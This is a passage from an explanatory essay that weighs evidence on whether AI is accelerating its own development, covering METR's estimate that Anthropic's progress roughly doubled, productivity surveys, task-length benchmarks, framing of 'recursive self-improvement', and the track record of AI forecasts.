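The physical process matters too. Ord calls the time an AI system takes to help build its successor the generation time. Growth can become infinite at a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, so a company can change the shape of the curve by imposing a minimum delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, although he recommended 60 to 90 days. Suppose that each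 model improves on the last by 10% and the wait is the only delay. A 14-day wait allows 26 generations a year, which multiply ability by about 12, while a 60-day wait allows six, which increase it by 77%. The 14-day wait therefore prevents infinite growth at a fixed date but would still allow very alarming growth.

Data can also suggest acceleration when every part of the total is growing at a steady rate. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noticed that the revenue of leading AI companies looked like steady exponential growth on a chart, but it had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. If one company's revenue starts at 90 and triples every year, while another's starts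 at 10 and grows tenfold every year, their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays the same.

### What the measurements show

Chalmers had to rely on Turing, but since 2025 researchers have been able to measure how much AI helps to build AI. The simplest measures count code. Anthropic has said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. In the second quarter of that year, its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if a line of code was worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree, and only Claude has checked his mathematics. The assumption that code kept its value is also doubtful, because people write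 more code of marginal value when writing it takes less effort.

People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are higher and less reliable. In METR's survey of May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of the work at 1.4 to 2 times. The same month, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that Anthropic's survey of its own staff gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

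Experiments avoid some of these problems. In METR's randomised trial of early 2025, programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In February 2026, METR estimated that programmers from the same group now took 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks AI had probably begun to help. It also thinks the true benefit may be larger than its estimate, because some of the developers and tasks with the most to gain were missing from the experiment. As AI becomes more useful, people may become less willing to take part in a study that makes them work without it.

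The most important evidence so far is METR's report of 5 November on Anthropic. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewing employees. As quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They judged more broadly that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

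METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI but called the figure uncertain. If the pace has doubled, AI would account for an increase equal to 80% of the original pace. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without people.

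The report superseded Anthropic's August estimate that the speed-up was less than a factor of two. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Anthropic had promised to take specific security measures before AI compressed two years of progress into one. It has since stated in a filing for its share sale that it has passed that threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models.

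A doubled pace is still not an explosion. Three explanations fit the scores:

1. Anthropic made one unusually large jump and then returned to its old pace. Ord points out that Mythos, a model it announced in April, came from a much bigger training run. Allowing for that, he gets a pace only 1.4 times the old one.
2. AI tools brought a lasting but limited gain, so progress now continues steadily at about twice its former rate.
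3. AI speeds up the work that produces better AI, and the pace will go on rising.

Only the last of these is an intelligence explosion. The unreleased models are evidence against the first, because they continue the steeper line after Mythos. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. These models are much less useful for distinguishing the second from the third. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within a year and thought there was a significant risk of faster acceleration, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

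AI probably did not start the acceleration. Mowshowitz reported in *Claude Mythos #3* that when Anthropic announced Mythos, it interviewed the people responsible and said the gains it could identify came from human research. METR likewise thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change. Their finding needn't contradict METR, since a company can spend more on staff and experiments while its computing power for training grows no faster than before.

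Anthropic's employees reported being about 12 times as productive with its best internal model, which is hard to reconcile with the company being only twice as fast. They may have exaggerated, but Thorstad's bottleneck could also explain the difference. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the company would be about twice as fast overall. Even if that 55% took no time at all, the company would be only 2.2 times as fast. On that assumption, much further acceleration would depend on AI taking over the remaining 45%.

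METR's finding is hard for readers to judge mainly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in ETV Bharat's version of the Associated Press story (2026), saying that full disclosure would risk giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to state exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. Without the redacted evidence, the public has to consider how likely METR would be to report a doubling if there had been none. Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. The finding is somewhat more credible because, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not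 expected a substantial acceleration.

Suppose the woman who began at 10% thinks a doubling of Anthropic's pace has a probability of 0.8 if an explosion is coming, and 0.4 if AI is merely an excellent tool. Seeing the doubling should raise her estimate to 18%. If the pace doubled again within a year, without faster growth in staff or computing power, a limited gain would be a much less plausible explanation, and she should raise her estimate much further.

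### Shorter tasks in real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam says he thinks benchmarks mislead forecasters about the work that matters most. Researchers at OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often their AI systems succeed at real tasks inside the companies. From these figures, Naam estimates that the systems succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's benchmark trend instead gives tasks 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

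Part of the gap was predictable. METR measures how long its tasks take generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the task's field might be up to ten times faster. Real work also includes vague requests and broken tools, and Naam tried to adjust for these.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so AI would close it in about 20 months if the length of real tasks doubled every four months, as METR's benchmark figures have done recently. Naam's more serious claim is therefore that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real task length grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But researchers may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

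Naam and METR could both be right. An AI that reliably completes only 16-minute tasks cannot run a research project, but thousands of copies could still speed up the people who do. METR was told that most of the help at Anthropic was of this kind. Naam's figures are therefore better evidence against AI soon doing research without people than against the doubling itself.

### How framing gets back into the numbers

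Whether an intelligence explosion seems to have begun can depend on how "recursive self-improvement" is defined. Ord uses the term even when humans do almost all the work, so by his definition it is already happening. The Indian Express reserves it for an AI that designs and develops its successor without human intervention. Amodei said on 30 November that models could not yet do this. A headline announcing recursive self-improvement could therefore be true in Ord's sense while readers understand it in the stricter one.

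A threshold can add drama in the same way. The difference between METR's estimate of 1.97 and Anthropic's threshold of 2 is tiny compared with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Passing 2 may matter for the company's commitments, but nothing in the research process need change at that point.

The choice of scale affects even Thorstad's argument that abilities grow only linearly. His examples include Elo ratings, which measure strength at chess and Go. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds of winning. Other measures can make growth look absurdly fast. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but, as Thorstad says, few people would conclude that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Transformer mentions estimates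 that automated research could multiply the pace of progress by two to 20, and also a "thousand-fold leap in capabilities" in a single year. These figures cannot be compared directly, because the first describes the speed of progress and the second an accumulated gain.

Forecasters must also choose how much failure to tolerate. METR's best-known chart shows the length of software tasks that AI completes half the time. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that the chart leaves out most of what people do. At an 80% success rate, the trend has a similar shape, but the tasks are much shorter. In 2025 many readers took the original study to mean that AGI was five years away, but Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that the study offered little evidence about AGI and weakened the case for the most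 aggressive forecasts.

It is harder still to choose the reference class, the group of past cases with which to compare the new one. World population shows how much this choice can matter. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years population had grown faster as it became larger, the pattern that leads towards an explosion. A well-known model from 1960 extended a curve of this kind and reached an infinite population in 2026. That year is almost over, and there are a little more than eight billion people, because growth slowed within decades of the forecast. A believer can cite the million years of acceleration and a sceptic can cite the sixty years since the forecast, and both are using real data. Choosing between them requires asking whether AI research has anything like the causes that slowed population growth.

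Vivid comparisons can turn a measurement back into a story. To explain METR's doubling, Rodriguez describes the two years in which Claude went from a chatbot that couldn't look at a photo to one that could work alone for more than 30 hours. She then imagines two years of progress taking six months, then three months, then six weeks. The description helps readers grasp what a doubling means. However, the sequence assumes that the pace will keep doubling, which METR considers possible but has not shown.

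### Dates, and the record of earlier ones

Forecasters who know this evidence still disagree by decades. After METR's report, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt moved substantially towards expecting superintelligence within one to two years, and his fellow researcher Buck Shlegeris gave companies about a one-in-three chance of building it within the next year. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had earlier expected a superhuman coder in about 2030. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100.

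Some of this gap exists because the forecasts answered different questions. The panel's definition of AGI required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas Lifland's coder needs only to program. An AI could automate AI research years before it became an excellent barrister. The panel also answered before METR published its report. But the different definitions cannot explain the whole gap, because a superintelligence in 2027 or 2028 would presumably meet the panel's standard more than twenty years before the panel's median date. The rest is a disagreement about whether automated research would quickly produce the abilities that the coder lacks.

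Forecasters have been badly wrong in both directions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they were nowhere near it. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". A newspaper report of this remark provoked Leo Szilard, by his own account, into thinking of the nuclear chain reaction, and the first reactor started up nine years later.

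Anyone can make either side look foolish by choosing the examples, so a fair comparison would have to collect forecasts before the results were known. Some recent forecasts are precise enough to check. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate of the speedup was about 2, and Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong.
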